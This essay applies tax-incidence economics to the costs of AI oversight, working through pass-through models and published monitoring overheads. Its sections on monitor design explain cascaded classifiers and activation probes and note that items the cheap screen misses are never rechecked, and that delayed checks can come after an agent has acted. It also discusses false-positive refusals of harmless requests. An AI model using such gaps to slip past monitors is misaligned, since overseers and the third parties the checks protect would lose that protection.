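# Who pays for AI oversight: developers, deployers, users and third parties

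## What AI oversight costs and who gets the bill

AI oversight is the work of checking what an AI system does and stepping in when needed. Software does most of the checking by monitoring the requests people send to a model, the model's answers and any actions it takes on a computer. People review a small part of what the software flags, and many people also check AI output as part of their regular jobs.

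AI oversight imposes four main burdens: the computing power used by monitors, the time people wait for checks to finish, the harmless requests blocked by mistake, and the hours of human review, which an employer pays for or a user does unpaid.

The party billed for these costs is often not the one that ends up worse off. A developer that pays to run a monitor can recover the money by raising its prices, or it can leave its prices alone and let customers wait longer. Economists have long studied who ends up bearing a tax, and much of their vocabulary applies here.

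### The parties

A *developer* is a company that trains a model and usually sells access to it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are developers. A *deployer* is an organisation that builds a model into its own product or work, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot. The *user* is the person or business that uses the finished product. A *third party* has no contract with the developer or the deployer but is still affected by the model's use, such as someone whose email account a thief hacks using a model.

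The roles of developer and deployer overlap. OpenAI is both when it sells ChatGPT directly to the public. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, pointed out in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) that a deployer that trains a model further on its own data becomes a kind of developer. When the agency asked the public who should answer for AI systems, some replies pointed to developers, because they know things about a model that nobody else knows, and others to deployers, because they know where and how people will use it, which often decides whether it does any damage. The agency concluded that both should be accountable, so in practice both have oversight work to pay for.

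People outside the sale can also bear costs. Workers may review alerts for low pay, or lose wages when their employer looks for savings. Investors may earn less. Taxpayers pay when a public body tests models or buys AI services. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals, calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release, and public money would presumably fund at least part of that.

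### How companies sell AI

Language models process text in *tokens*, small units that are often a word or a piece of a word. Deployers usually buy access through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets one program call another, and pay by the token. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listing gives a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those rates, a 500-token request costs half a cent and a 300-token answer costs 1.5 cents, for a total of two cents.

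A published OpenAI rate card lists separate charges for input, output and cached input, which is text the system has already processed and can reuse cheaply. It lists no charge for safety checks. If a monitor also reads those 800 tokens, either the two cents covers the cost or OpenAI pays it from its own funds, and the customer can't tell which.

Individuals more often pay a flat monthly subscription fee with usage limits. Under a newer arrangement, some large customers pay only when the AI completes a task, as The Information reported in *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. The payment method affects who loses when a safety check goes wrong. If a check blocks a harmless request and the task fails, a developer that charges per completed task loses its fee, whereas one that charges a subscription keeps the fee and the subscriber bears the loss.

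### One request and its four costs

Suppose a tutoring company has built a homework helper on a developer's model, and a student asks it how the influenza virus enters a human cell. The company's software adds instructions, perhaps to answer at school level, and sends them with the question to the developer through the API.

It may also attach a code that stands for the student without revealing the student's name. OpenAI's guide *Safety checks* recommends such codes so that OpenAI can block one misbehaving person rather than a deployer's entire business. The tutoring company has to write and maintain the software that does this, so it does some oversight work before the model produces any output.

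**Monitoring compute.** When a request arrives, the developer runs a *safety classifier* on it, a model that labels requests or answers as allowed or not allowed. Classifiers also need processing power, so developers try not to run an expensive one on everything. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage design. The first stage screens every exchange with a detector that needs very little extra computing because it reuses calculations the main model has already made. A stronger classifier that uses more computing then looks only at the exchanges the detector flags. OpenAI similarly uses smaller, faster classifiers to pick out the content that its large one should assess, according to its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. The developer pays for this at first, and published estimates of the extra computing run from about 1% to about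 24%.

**Delay.** The student's question mentions a virus and how it enters cells, so the faster detector flags it and the slower check begins. Chatbots normally show an answer as the model writes it, but OpenAI may hold this one back until the extra check finishes, and suggests that deployers show a loading spinner in the meantime. The student bears the delay, and the tutoring company also loses if the student gives up and goes elsewhere.

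A developer can avoid the wait by running the check alongside the answer or afterwards, but then the check may come too late. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* guide, which covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer), warns deployers that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a problem, and that stopping the request does not undo it. The shorter wait therefore weakens protection, and whoever was using the agent sometimes has to clean up afterwards.

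If the slower check also wrongly blocks the question, even though the answer is in any biology textbook, the result is a **false-positive refusal**. Anthropic tells customers in *Refusals and fallback* that useful work in the life sciences can trigger its biology classifier. The tutoring company can set up a *fallback*, which sends the blocked request to another, often less capable, model. The student then gets a later and possibly worse answer. Anthropic charges for only some kinds of refusal, but every blocked attempt counts towards the customer's rate limit, the cap on how much it can send in a given period.

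The opposite mistake is a missed harm, where the classifier lets a dangerous request through. Classifiers commonly give each request a score, and the developer picks the score at which a request is blocked. A stricter setting catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. A better classifier can reduce both mistakes, as Anthropic says its newer design did, but with any given classifier the developer has to trade one against the other. The two mistakes also tend to hurt different people. A student whose question is blocked can complain or switch products, and the tutoring company can switch to another developer. The victim of a missed harm may never have dealt with the developer, and so can't respond by taking their business elsewhere.

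**Human review.** Oversight may at some point require a human reviewer, who can work for the developer, work for the deployer, or be the user. At OpenAI, the most serious alerts from the monitoring of its own training and testing page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives those teams 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false; otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. For deployers, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* guide recommends that, wherever possible, a human review a model's output before anyone relies on it, and that a human monitor the channel through which users report problems. If the tutoring company follows this advice, it needs staff for both tasks. OpenAI's customer help page *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* advises users, after some stopped chats, to review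 the work the agent has already done and see whether it looks safe.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) puts the share of AI agent activity at those companies that reaches dedicated human safety review below 0.01%. Human review is still not cheap, because people cost so much more than tokens. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, for example, one minute of attention costs a dollar, fifty times the two-cent answer above.

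### Who gets the bill and who bears the cost

A sales tax shows the difference between who sends in the money and who bears the cost. The law makes the shop send the tax to the government, but the customer usually ends up paying it, as the Tax Foundation's *Tax Incidence* explains. Suppose a $20 book is subject to a new $1 tax, which the shop must send to the government whatever price it charges. If the shop raises the price to $21, the customer bears the whole tax. If the shop fears losing customers and charges $20.50, it keeps only $19.50 after tax, so it and the customer each bear half.

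Economists call the duty to pay a tax its *legal* or *statutory incidence*, and the resulting loss its *economic incidence*. The loss can fall on workers instead of buyers or owners. US law splits the payroll tax equally between employers and employees, but *The Distribution of Tax Burdens* (Metcalf and Fullerton, 2002) reports that the standard view among economists is that employees bear all of it. Employers offer lower wages than they otherwise would, and workers mostly stay in their jobs.

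The legal incidence of an AI oversight cost falls on whoever is billed for it or is responsible for it by law or contract. The economic incidence falls on whoever ends up worse off once prices, quality, wages and behaviour have adjusted. The developer bears the legal incidence of the classifier that read the student's question. If the developer raises its token price to cover the classifier, the cost passes to the tutoring company, and if the company then raises its fees, to the student's parents. If neither raises its prices, the investors in one firm or the other probably earn a little less. How much of a cost is passed on depends largely on how easily each side can go elsewhere.

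The comparison with taxes is imperfect. The loss from a delay falls on the person waiting, without any bill. Unlike a tax, oversight also provides some protection, so a person who bears part of the burden may get something back. Even for taxes, the textbook theory has exceptions. Under that theory, it makes no difference which side of a sale is legally required to pay, because prices adjust to the same result either way. Benzarti, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reviewed mounting evidence that it sometimes does make a difference. Billing rules may therefore affect who loses in the end.

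### Passing on a cost without raising the price

In August 2026 OpenAI estimated the computing cost of its expanded internal monitoring at roughly a fifth of that of the computing being monitored. A spokesperson said the company would not pass this cost on to customers, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Taken at face value, that statement covers the prices customers pay but not the service they get for their money, which a company could cut back in several ways.

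One way a developer could pass the cost of oversight on to users is by tightening usage limits. If monitoring took up scarce processors, the developer could lower its limits without changing its prices. A $20 subscription that covered 80 requests instead of 100 would cost 25 cents a request instead of 20, an increase of a quarter. Recent changes at Anthropic show that the same fee can buy more or less from one month to the next, and that capacity is one reason. In May 2026 the company doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, for most subscribers and dropped a reduction that had applied to some of them at busy times. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced these changes together with a large new supply of computing capacity. A later promotion raised the weekly limits until the end of August, and Anthropic told subscribers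 that their plan and billing would stay the same when the limits returned to normal. Anthropic did not link any of these changes to oversight in its announcements.

Slower service and weaker models work in much the same way. In mid-2026 some users of OpenAI products saw a message that their request needed extra safety checks and that they could retry with a faster model, which might be worse at complex requests. Users could either wait or risk a worse answer, and neither loss shows up in a price index.

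Companies can also pass work and risk to others. According to OpenAI, if a deployer does not give each user an identifying code, one person's suspicious requests about hacking may cause the whole organisation to lose access temporarily. The deployer can either do the extra engineering or accept that risk. Employers can also pass the work to their staff. An employer that tells employees to check every AI draft, without giving them more time or pay, keeps oversight out of its budget by adding to their workload.

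### The evidence, and what companies leave out

Public price lists and billing rules are the strongest evidence of who pays for AI oversight, but they can't show what a service would have cost without it. Companies sometimes publish a figure for one system, but they choose and define it themselves. The best evidence on moderators and data workers tends to come from journalists and researchers who have interviewed them about pay and conditions. Studies of hospitals, offices and other workplaces can measure how long staff spend checking AI output. Economic models fill some of the remaining gaps by showing how a cost would change under stated assumptions, though this is weaker evidence than observing the change.

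Companies rarely publish a full oversight budget. OpenAI's 20% is a share of the inference computing (the computing used to run models) that it monitors, and the company did not say how much of its total computing that covers. The overhead would be 2% of total computing if monitoring covered a tenth of it, and 10% if it covered half. The 20% figure dates from August and may not describe the present system, because by November OpenAI was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The figure also leaves out the salaries of staff who are paged by alerts and the cost of delayed research. OpenAI wrote that tightening the security of its research systems had brought "great cost and delays", but did not give an amount.

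## How a cost passes from the firm billed to the people who bear it

Because little has been published about oversight budgets, much of what we can say about who ends up paying comes from tax theory. A monitor that costs a developer 40 cents per unit sold affects the developer's pricing in the same way as a 40-cent tax, at least as long as the monitor doesn't change how much buyers want the product.

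### Elasticity

An *elasticity* measures how strongly buyers or sellers respond to a change in price. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. If a 10% rise in token prices led customers to buy 5% fewer tokens, the elasticity would be 0.5. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers increase what they offer when the price they receive rises by 1%.

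How much of a cost is passed on depends on how long people have had to react. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software firms buy access to many companies' models. They estimated that customers take about five and a half weeks to make half of their eventual response to a change in the models on offer, because they have to test a new model on their own work and adapt their software to it. A price rise that seems to cost a developer nothing in the first week may therefore cost it substantial sales by the third month.

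The *pass-through rate* is the amount by which a price rises when the cost of each unit rises by one dollar. In a market with many sellers, none of them big enough to influence the price, it depends only on the two elasticities:

pass-through rate = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

With a supply elasticity of 1.5 and a demand elasticity of 0.5, the pass-through rate is 0.75. A cost of 40 cents per unit then raises the price by 30 cents, and sellers bear the other 10 cents. Fullerton and Metcalf's survey *Tax Incidence* (2002) explains that each side tries to avoid the burden by changing its behaviour, and the side that finds this harder bears more of the burden. If sellers can raise or lower output without changing their cost per unit, the supply elasticity is infinite and the price rises by the full 40 cents.

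### Sellers with market power

Few parts of the AI industry look like that. The other extreme is a monopolist, which chooses its own price. If demand is a straight line and every unit costs the same to make, a monopolist passes on exactly half of a per-unit cost. The demand line is P = a − bQ, where P is the price, Q the quantity sold, a the price at which nobody buys and b the slope of the line. If each unit costs c, profit is (a − bQ − c)Q, which is largest when Q = (a − c)/2b. The price is then P = (a + c)/2, so an extra dollar of cost per unit adds 50 cents to the price. The monopolist doesn't pass on more because it already charges well above cost, and it would lose that margin on each customer it drove away.

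Economists often describe competition among a few firms with a model that goes back to the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot. Each firm decides how much to sell, taking its rivals' quantities as given, and the total determines the price. With n identical firms, straight-line demand and constant unit costs, the price is (a + nc)/(n + 1), where c is the unit cost and a is the price at which demand falls to zero. If every firm's unit cost rises by the same amount, the price therefore rises by n/(n + 1) of the increase, which is two thirds for two firms, three quarters for three and ten elevenths for ten. If the firms instead sell identical products and compete by undercutting each other's prices, even two of them will push the price down to cost, and buyers then bear the whole of any cost increase.

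Market concentration gives a rough count of the firms competing in AI. The usual index adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the index for the language-model market fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is equivalent to going from about 2.2 equal firms to about 4.8. In Cournot's formula, those firm counts would mean that pass-through rose from about 69% to about 83%. This is only an indication, because the companies' models are far from identical.

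Pass-through also depends on the shape of the demand curve. If demand has a constant elasticity of 3 instead of following a straight line, a monopolist raises its price by $1.50 for every extra dollar of cost. Economists call a price rise larger than the cost increase *overshifting*. Fullerton and Metcalf's survey describes a study of the 1983 increase in the US cigarette tax, in which a tax rise of 8 cents a pack went with a price rise of 16 cents. It also describes a study of 12 everyday goods in 155 cities that found substantial overshifting for more than half of the goods, though other work on clothing prices found little or none. A pass-through rate above 100% for AI oversight would be surprising, but the theory allows it.

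### One developer, three deployers and a 40-cent monitor

AI services often pass through more than one company on the way to the user, so a cost can shrink or grow at each step. In an invented example, one developer sells an AI service to three competing deployers, who sell it on to users. Each unit, which might be one finished report, costs the developer $2.00 to produce, and the deployers' only cost is what they pay the developer. At a price of $10 nobody buys, and each one-cent cut in the price sells one more unit. With these numbers, the developer charges the deployers $6.00 per unit, the deployers charge users $7.00, and together they sell 300 units.

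Now the developer adds a monitor that costs $0.40 per unit. Because the developer is the only supplier and the three deployers' demand is also a straight line, it raises its price by half that amount, $0.20. The deployers, as Cournot competitors, pass on three quarters of this increase, so the retail price rises by $0.15 to $7.15. Sales fall by 5%, to 285 units.

The table gives each party's loss in cents for every unit sold before the change.

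| | Higher price or thinner margin | Profit on lost sales | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Three deployers together | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Users | 15 | – | 15 |
| Everyone | 40 | 25 | 65 |

These figures are first-order approximations for a small change and leave out the interaction between the two kinds of loss. The exact totals are 39, 9.75 and about 14.6 cents.

The losses total 65 cents, although the monitor costs only 40. The first column shows how the three groups split the cost of the monitor, and the second shows the profit lost on sales that no longer happen. The developer used to make $4.00 on each unit and the deployers $1.00, so losing 5% of sales costs them 20 cents and 5 cents per original unit, respectively. The users who stop buying lose almost nothing, because they were barely willing to buy at $7.00. In a competitive market the second column would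 be close to zero, because a seller whose price equals its cost gives up no profit when it loses a sale.

Weyl and Fabinger (2012) derived general formulas for how firms and consumers bear a cost in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2013. A monopolist bears all of a small per-unit cost, and consumers bear an additional amount equal to that cost multiplied by the pass-through rate. Together, n Cournot competitors lose a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/n) × pass-through rate of any rise in their unit cost. The three deployers therefore lose 1 − (2/3 × 3/4), or one half, of their 20-cent increase, which is the 10 cents in the table.

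The developer was already charging the most profitable price, so raising it after adding the monitor recovers little of the lost profit. If it kept the price at $6.00, its profit would fall by $120, from $1,200 to $1,080. Raising the price to $6.20 limits the fall to $117, which saves only $3. A developer in this position could truthfully report both that it had passed on half of the cost and that its profits had fallen by about as much as the monitor cost.

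When sellers have market power, the pass-through rate is a poor guide to anyone's share of the burden. The retail price rises by 37.5% of the monitor's cost, but users bear only about 23% of the combined losses. The two percentages would be equal under perfect competition.

In this model, the cost falls on the same people whichever firm gets the bill. If the deployers had to buy the monitor themselves, the developer would have to cut its price to $5.80 to keep enough of their business, and users would still pay $7.15. Benzarti reviewed the tax evidence and found that real prices do not always adjust this way.

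More competition among developers would change how much of the cost is passed on. If there were five developers, all facing the same 40-cent cost, the price to deployers would rise by about 33 cents and the retail price by 25. This holds only if all five face the cost, because a developer that bears it alone has to compete with rivals whose prices haven't risen.

### Fixed costs and per-token costs

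The 40 cents in the example is a *per-unit cost*, which the developer pays again with every sale. Much oversight spending is instead a *fixed cost*. Building a classifier or testing a model before release, for example, costs the same whether the company sells a thousand units or a billion. A fixed cost does not change which price earns the firm the most, so as long as the firm stays in business, it has no reason to change its price, and its owners bear the cost.

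Deployers may not stay in business, though. In the example, each deployer earns $100 before the monitor. If a new rule requires each to spend $90 on a human reviewer, all three stay, the retail price remains $7.00 and each has $10 left. If the reviewer costs $110, they can't all stay. One leaves, and the other two raise the price to $7.33 because they face less competition. Users then lose more than twice as much per unit as they did from the 40-cent monitor. A fixed cost can therefore leave prices unchanged up to some point and then raise them a lot. Small deployers are usually the first to leave because they have fewer sales to spread the cost over.

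A fixed cost can also lead developers to delay releases. Zhang and colleagues model a company that pays a fixed amount for each release to cover evaluation, safety work and setting up the service. The higher that amount, the bigger the improvement the company waits for before releasing a model. Waiting costs buyers money because most savings come from new models. According to Zhang and colleagues, the price of a given level of capability falls by about 71% a year, while models already on sale mostly keep their prices. At that rate, if every developer released a month later, buyers would pay roughly 11% more for the same capability. A delay at one developer would cost them much less, because the leading models in the data faced a comparable release from a rival more than once every two weeks.

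### Subscriptions

Under a subscription, the developer's costs rise with every request, but the subscriber's bill doesn't. Suppose a monitor costs a fifth of a cent per request. A light user who sends 50 requests a month adds 10 cents to the developer's costs, and a heavy user who sends 950 adds $1.90. If there are equal numbers of each, the average is $1.00 a month, and a developer that passed on half of this would raise everyone's fee by 50 cents. The light user would pay five times what it costs to monitor their requests, and the heavy user about a quarter. Extra requests would still be free, so the higher fee would give neither user a reason to send fewer.

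Tighter usage limits affect only people who would have gone over the new cap. For them, the limits raise what *If you don't know, you can pass* (2019), a note by the economics consultancy Oxera, calls the "effective" price. Heavy users, who cause most of the monitoring cost, therefore bear most of the loss, and light users may never notice.

A deployer that pays by the token and charges its customers a flat fee per employee pays more as soon as the token price rises, but it may have to wait until those customers' contracts come up for renewal before it can raise its own price.

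### When buyers want the oversight

Some oversight also benefits the people who pay for it, which the discussion so far has left out. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files, for example, may want a monitor that stops the agent from deleting them. Users who value the monitor will pay more for the product, so demand rises, and part of the cost they bear pays for something they want.

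The table uses the same invented supply chain to show how much this changes. The monitor's cost stays at 40 cents, while the amount users think it is worth to them per unit varies. A negative value means the monitor makes the product worse, for instance by refusing harmless requests. All figures are in cents.

| Value of the monitor to users | Rise in retail price | Users' loss after counting that value | Developer's loss |
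|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 9 | 19 | 50 |
| 0 | 15 | 15 | 40 |
| 30 | 34 | 4 | 10 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Users lose less when the retail price rises more, so judging their losses by price alone would rank the cases in reverse. When users value the monitor at 30 cents, the price rises more than twice as much as when they don't care about it, yet they are much better off than in that case. When the monitor annoys them, they lose the most, but the price barely rises because companies can't charge as much for a worse product. If users valued the monitor at more than 40 cents, every group would gain, and the developer would have a commercial reason to add it without being asked.

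The economist Lawrence Summers made the same kind of argument about jobs in "Some Simple Economics of Mandated Benefits" (1989). If the government makes employers provide health insurance, hiring becomes more expensive. But workers who want the insurance will accept lower wages for it, and if they value it at what it costs, wages fall by that amount and employment need not fall. If a tax funds insurance for everybody instead, people get it whether or not they take the job, so they have no reason to accept lower pay for it.

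Gruber (1994) tested the idea on US rules that required health insurance to cover childbirth, which made it more expensive to insure workers who might have children. He found little effect on how much the affected group worked. Their wages fell by the full cost of the benefit, according to a summary by Healthcare Economist (2006), an economics blog. This fits Summers's account well, but it doesn't prove that workers thought the benefit was worth its cost, because wages can also fall when workers have few alternatives. By the standard formula in Fullerton and Metcalf's survey, if labour demand has an elasticity of 1 and labour supply has an elasticity of 0.25, wages absorb 80% of a labour cost even when workers get nothing in return.

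Employers who have to provide counselling or extra training to the people who review AI output may pass the cost on to them through lower pay. The reviewers might accept this because they value the help or because they can't easily find other work, and we can't tell which from the wage alone.

Summers noted two limits to his argument that matter for AI. First, if wages can't fall, the cost causes unemployment instead. Similarly, a developer that won't change its list price would tighten usage limits or slow its service. Second, mandated benefits help only people who have jobs, and demand for an AI product likewise reflects only what buyers want. A classifier that stops a stranger from using a model to break into someone's email protects a person who may not be a customer, so it gives customers little reason to pay more. The first 40-cent example, in which demand doesn't rise, fits that kind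 of oversight better.

### Where AI markets depart from the model

The examples assume that every company charges the price that earns it the most profit today, though there is some reason to doubt this. A profit-maximising firm never keeps a price at which its demand elasticity is below 1, because it could raise the price and take in more money while spending less on production. Zhang and colleagues put the elasticity for a typical model version on OpenRouter at about 0.7, but acknowledge that this may be too low if expensive models have advantages that the data miss. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a figure just above 1, but mostly from customers switching between companies that host the same model, which is easier than switching models.

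Another explanation is that some developers underprice their models, perhaps even below cost, to gain customers. The pricing of two heavily used models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's V4 Flash, is consistent with this. Both started at promotional prices, which their developers raised once the models became popular. A developer in the promotional phase might absorb the whole cost of a new monitor at its investors' expense and recover the money from customers a year later. A study of first-year prices would then find no pass-through.

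Even without promotions, the timing of price changes makes oversight costs hard to trace. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models, whose developers control who may run them, mostly keep their launch price. Weighted by usage, their prices changed in only 0.9% of weeks. If a developer adds a monitor to a model already on sale, the list price probably won't change immediately. The developer may include the cost in the next model's launch price, where nobody outside the company can separate it from the cost of everything else that is new. This makes it very hard to use prices to check a promise like OpenAI's not to pass on the cost of its internal monitoring.

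Cloud companies that resell closed models charge almost exactly what the developer charges, typically because their contracts require it, so they pass on any price rise in full. Open models, which anyone may host, are closer to a textbook market with many sellers. Demirer and colleagues counted more than 20 hosts for some open models, and found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar ability. Hosts with such thin margins could hardly absorb a new per-token cost, and if all of them had to pay it, they would probably add most of it to their prices.

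The examples' assumption that a company can always produce another unit at the same cost fails when processors are scarce. If monitoring takes up a tenth of a fixed stock of processors, the developer has a tenth less capacity to sell, and either the price rises until customers want a tenth less or the developer has to ration. The customer's loss then depends on how scarce processors are and may have little to do with the cost of running the monitor. The rule about competition can also fail. Ritz (2023), in *Does competition increase pass-through?*, showed that stronger competition can lower the pass-through rate if each extra unit costs even modestly more to produce than the last.

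Finally, users respond differently to price, which the examples ignore. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, describes demand as inelastic overall but very uneven across users. Businesses pay high prices for critical work, often because the cost is trivial compared with the value they get, while hobbyists favour cheaper models. If a developer raises its price to cover a monitor, most of the extra money will probably come from businesses. Hobbyists who switch to another model may pay nothing towards the monitor and still be worse off, because they like the new model less.

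## The computing cost of automated monitoring

Developers have published some figures for the computing cost of automated monitoring, unlike most other oversight costs. They usually give a *monitoring overhead*, the computing used for safety checks as a percentage of the computing being checked. The published overheads differ by a factor of more than twenty, partly because the monitors do different jobs and companies calculate the percentage in different ways.

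### Why checking everything is expensive

The simplest monitor is a second large model that reads every exchange. Suppose GPT-6 Astra is used to check its own output in the two-cent exchange described earlier, which had a 500-token request and a 300-token answer. It has to read those 800 tokens, plus perhaps 1,000 tokens of instructions about what to allow, and it might write 200 tokens of reasoning before giving a verdict. At OpenAI's list prices, the reading costs 1.8 cents and the reasoning 1 cent, so the check costs 2.8 cents, 40% more than the exchange.

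A smaller model can do the same job for much less. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to many companies' models, lists GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, at $0.22 per million input tokens and $1.32 per million output tokens. Using Luna as the checker reduces the cost to about 0.07 cents, or 3.3% of the price of the exchange.

A classifier trained for one task can need even less computing power, because it needs no instructions and writes no reasoning. Anthropic's first version used two, one for requests and one for answers. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first produced a single token per request and the second produced no tokens, only a score. The paper estimates the overhead by averaging the lengths of 1,000 exchanges sampled from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, and calculating how many tokens each classifier would process. The classifiers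 still had to read everything, and the estimated overhead was 23.7%.

### Screening first and escalating

The two-stage design described earlier, known as a *cascade*, avoids most of that reading. Only what the cheap screen flags goes on to the stronger check, so the cost is:

average cost per exchange = cost of the screen + (share escalated × cost of the stronger check)

If a nearly free screen escalates one exchange in twenty, even the 2.8-cent Astra check costs an average of only 0.14 cents per exchange. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, traces this screening approach to 2001 work on image recognition, in which a quick first test ruled out most candidates and left the ambiguous ones to slower tests.

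The screen has to be very cheap because it is the only part that runs on all traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate version of Anthropic's system in which the screen cost about a third as much as the stronger classifier and escalated roughly 10% of traffic, so the screen accounted for about 77% of the total cost.

They then replaced it with a *linear probe*. A language model computes a long list of internal numbers, called activations, as it produces each token. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. For a model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations,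 some 21,000 times as many.

In a trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of a month's real traffic. Google got a similar saving by combining a probe with a small Gemini model. *Exstill* (2026), a technical paper that reviews several companies' monitors, reports that this combination did better than the small model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

*Exstill* also points out that this saving creates a risk, because the stronger check is run only on what the screen flags. If the screen misses something, no later check will catch it, and the person harmed may be a third party. A developer can reduce that risk by sending more cases to the stronger check, but then it pays for more of the expensive checks.

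### What Anthropic's percentages measure

Anthropic's public account of this work gives three figures: 23.7% extra compute for the first classifiers, a 50% increase for a stronger single-stage design that reads requests and answers together, and about 1% for the two-stage system of January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the 50% is relative to the computing used by the earlier classifiers, not by Claude itself. If those classifiers used 23.7% of the model's computing, the stronger design would use about 36%.

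The paper measures each version's compute relative to the earlier classifiers, which it sets at 100. The single-stage design uses 150, the intermediate cascade 27.8 and the final system 3.5. The earlier classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, so the final system would add about 0.8% (3.5% of 23.7%), close to the 1% that Anthropic published. This conversion is rough because the versions guarded different Claude models.

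Only part of the improvement came from the cascade. A newer version of the strong classifier, with more efficient software around it, cut costs by a factor of three before any screening. Developers' oversight costs may therefore keep falling for the same reason as their other computing costs.

The 1% figure also depends on which model the classifier monitors. Anthropic gives it for Claude Opus 4.0, a large and expensive model. The same classifier would add about 5% to the cost of running a model that was a fifth as expensive, so small models can look over-monitored even when the monitor costs the same in dollars.

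None of these percentages includes the cost of building the system. For example, people spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final version for weaknesses, which would cost about $104,000 at an illustrative $60 an hour. This is a fixed cost, so in the standard model it gives Anthropic no reason to raise its prices.

### OpenAI's 16% and 20%

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some launches. The company uses an internal model called Safety Reasoner, which reasons about whether a piece of content breaks a written policy. It has checked text on sensitive subjects, as well as images and video while OpenAI's systems were still generating them.

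That 16% is a share of all computing, including the safety reasoning itself, so it equals 19% of the other computing (16 ÷ 84). Conversely, a monitor that adds 20% to the work it checks uses 16.7% of the total (20 ÷ 120). On the same base, OpenAI's figures for October 2025 and August 2026 are almost equal, though they describe different systems and the earlier one is a maximum.

| System | Published figure | Base | Added to the work checked |
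|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first classifiers | 23.7% | Model's own computing | 23.7% |
| Anthropic's stronger single-stage design | 50% more | First classifiers | About 36% |
| Anthropic's two-stage system | About 1% | Model's own computing | About 1% |
| OpenAI's safety reasoning | Up to 16% | Total computing | Up to about 19% |
| OpenAI's expanded internal monitoring | About 20% | Monitored inference | About 20% |

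OpenAI also wrote that it often begins a launch with strict policies and a lot of computing power for Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. If it then uses less computing power too, the overhead is highest in the weeks after launch. Developers set a model's list price at launch and seldom change it, so the price could reflect an oversight cost that later shrinks.

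The 20% covers a different kind of work. In August 2026 OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. It extended the requirement to all other tool use by Astra after determining that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power needed for monitoring varied substantially between workloads.

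Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems both begin with detectors that need little computing power and inspect the model's internal activity at every token, yet Anthropic's adds about 1% to computing costs and OpenAI's about 20%. One likely reason is that Anthropic's classifiers cover a narrow set of dangers, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's cover unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, and their later stages review an agent's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of its actions. A single agent task can involve far more text than a chat. OpenAI may also escalate a larger share of activity to the later stages, but it hasn't published that figure.

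eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described the overhead as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. That overstates it. The monitor would take a sixth of the combined computing even if OpenAI monitored everything on the cluster, and less if the cluster also did work outside the monitored inference, such as updating a model during training.

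### Will customers pay for OpenAI's monitoring?

OpenAI's promise not to charge customers for the new monitoring comes from a spokesperson's statement to Thomas Claburn of The Register, a technology news site. According to The Next Web, the spokesperson said that the cost reflects internal research and will not be passed on. But eWeek reports that OpenAI will not pass it on *directly*, a weaker promise that would still allow OpenAI to charge more for its next model.

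At its narrowest, the statement means that no one's bill will list a separate charge for monitoring. That is easy to believe, but OpenAI's published rate card lists no charge for safety checks of any kind, so the absence of a monitoring charge is little evidence of who bears the cost.

The statement might also mean that OpenAI won't raise its current prices. This is a slightly stronger claim, but developers of closed models rarely change list prices after launch anyway, so a stable price after August would be weak evidence that customers weren't paying the cost.

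Falling costs make the test even harder. *OpenAI engineers claim to discover way to cut inference costs in half* (Hess, 2026) reported a large efficiency gain about seven weeks before the monitoring announcement. Suppose a task used to cost OpenAI $1.00 to run and now costs 50 cents. Adding 20% for monitoring brings it to 60 cents. OpenAI could then cut its price and still pass on the cost of monitoring, because it might have cut the price further without the monitor. Customers wouldn't complain, because they wouldn't know a larger discount had been possible.

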